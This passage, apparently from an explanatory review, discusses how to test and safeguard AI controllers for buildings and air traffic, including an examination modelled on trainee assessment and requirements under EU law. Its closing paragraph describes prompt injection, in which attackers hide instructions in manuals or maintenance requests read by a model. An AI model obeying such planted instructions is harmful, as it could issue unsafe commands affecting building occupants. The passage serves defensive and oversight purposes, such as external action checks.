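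A saving of that size would be valuable, but it is an average, so it doesn't show how often someone had to correct the model. A controller can also save energy by making rooms less comfortable. If the model had made one decision an hour, day and night, the trial would have included about 1,260 decisions. Even if none were harmful, the upper bound on the rate of harmful decisions would be about 1 in 420.

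The trial was also shorter than a full heating or cooling season, which is the minimum Neubauer and colleagues want for systems that learn people's comfort preferences. For any trial in the near term, they ask for:

- answers based on trusted documents, measurements or logs from the building;
- human review before any output that could affect safety takes effect;
- safety limits enforced outside the language model;
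- a fallback controller or manual override that works without the model;
- records of prompts, sources, answers and human corrections;
- tests on real data from the building before use.

For models with more than an advisory role, they also propose safety layers that include independent sensor watchdogs, which would detect danger without relying on the model. They found no such layers in current prototypes for buildings.

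### An examination designed for people

Another way to look for unsafe behaviour is to test an AI controller as if it were a human trainee. In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) adapted the basic course that NATS, a British air traffic control provider, uses for its trainees, and tested two conventional programs on it. Hawk follows rules drawn from expert interviews, and Falcon searches for efficient flight paths. Neither uses a language model, but the same test would work for any controller that can operate the simulator.

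Developers can practise on about 30 exercises but cannot see the examination exercises. Each program controls traffic in three half-hour runs. Instructors watch, grade several skills and write reports explaining their grades. A separate assessor reads the reports and marks each skill as satisfactory or unsatisfactory. A program must be satisfactory in every skill to pass.

| Program and date | Skills marked satisfactory | Skills marked unsatisfactory |
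|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Coordination | Safety, controlling, planning |
| Hawk, January 2025 | None | All four |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Controlling, planning, coordination | Safety |

The safety grades are the most useful result. Aircraft must stay at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. The assessor commented that both programs maintained this separation, so a test that only counted violations would have found nothing wrong. But trainees must also ensure separation, which means giving instructions that keep aircraft apart even if no further instructions follow or a pilot responds late. The assessor noted that Hawk failed to do this six times and gave one unsafe instruction.

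A driving examiner can spot a dangerous method before it causes an accident, even though ninety minutes in traffic is too short to prove a low failure rate. Examining how a language model makes decisions could help in the same way. A grid operator might notice that a model keeps power lines just below their limits, leaving no margin for the next fault, even though it has never caused an overload.

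The method depends on the examiners and the simulator, and Carvell and colleagues tested both. At least seven instructors graded each of 19 runs by trainees or programs. Their agreement was 0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and they graded programs about as consistently as they graded people. To test the simulator, the researchers replayed trainees' instructions and compared the flight paths with the college's records. In each exercise, between 92% and 100% of the aircraft stayed within 2.5 nautical miles and 500 feet of the recorded paths. The researchers checked the rest by hand.

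Some of Hawk's improvement may be specific to the exercises used to test it. Its developers changed it after reading the first reports, and the second examination seems to have used the same three exercises. Testing it on new hidden exercises would show how much it had improved in general.

### Legal and security requirements

The trainee examination has a legal basis, because UK regulations set out what a new controller must learn. Carvell and colleagues plan to talk to the regulator about more formal ways of approving software.

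The European Union's AI Act covers many more systems. Under the Act, AI is high-risk if it is intended as a safety component in road traffic or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Providers of such systems will have to manage risks, keep logs, allow for human oversight and achieve suitable accuracy and robustness, but the Act sets no maximum failure rate. Its effect on a layered system may depend on which part protects people, which at Lai and colleagues' intersection is the fixed list of phases rather than the language model.

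Privacy law can rule out the use of hosted models. Neubauer and colleagues note that the EU's data protection rules cover thermal images and records of who is in a building. If an owner has to keep such data on site, a hosted model couldn't be used to process it.

They also warn about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads, such as a manual or a maintenance request. Software should check where the text came from and what the model does with it. An action check outside the model can also reject a forbidden command, whether it resulted from an attack or an ordinary mistake.
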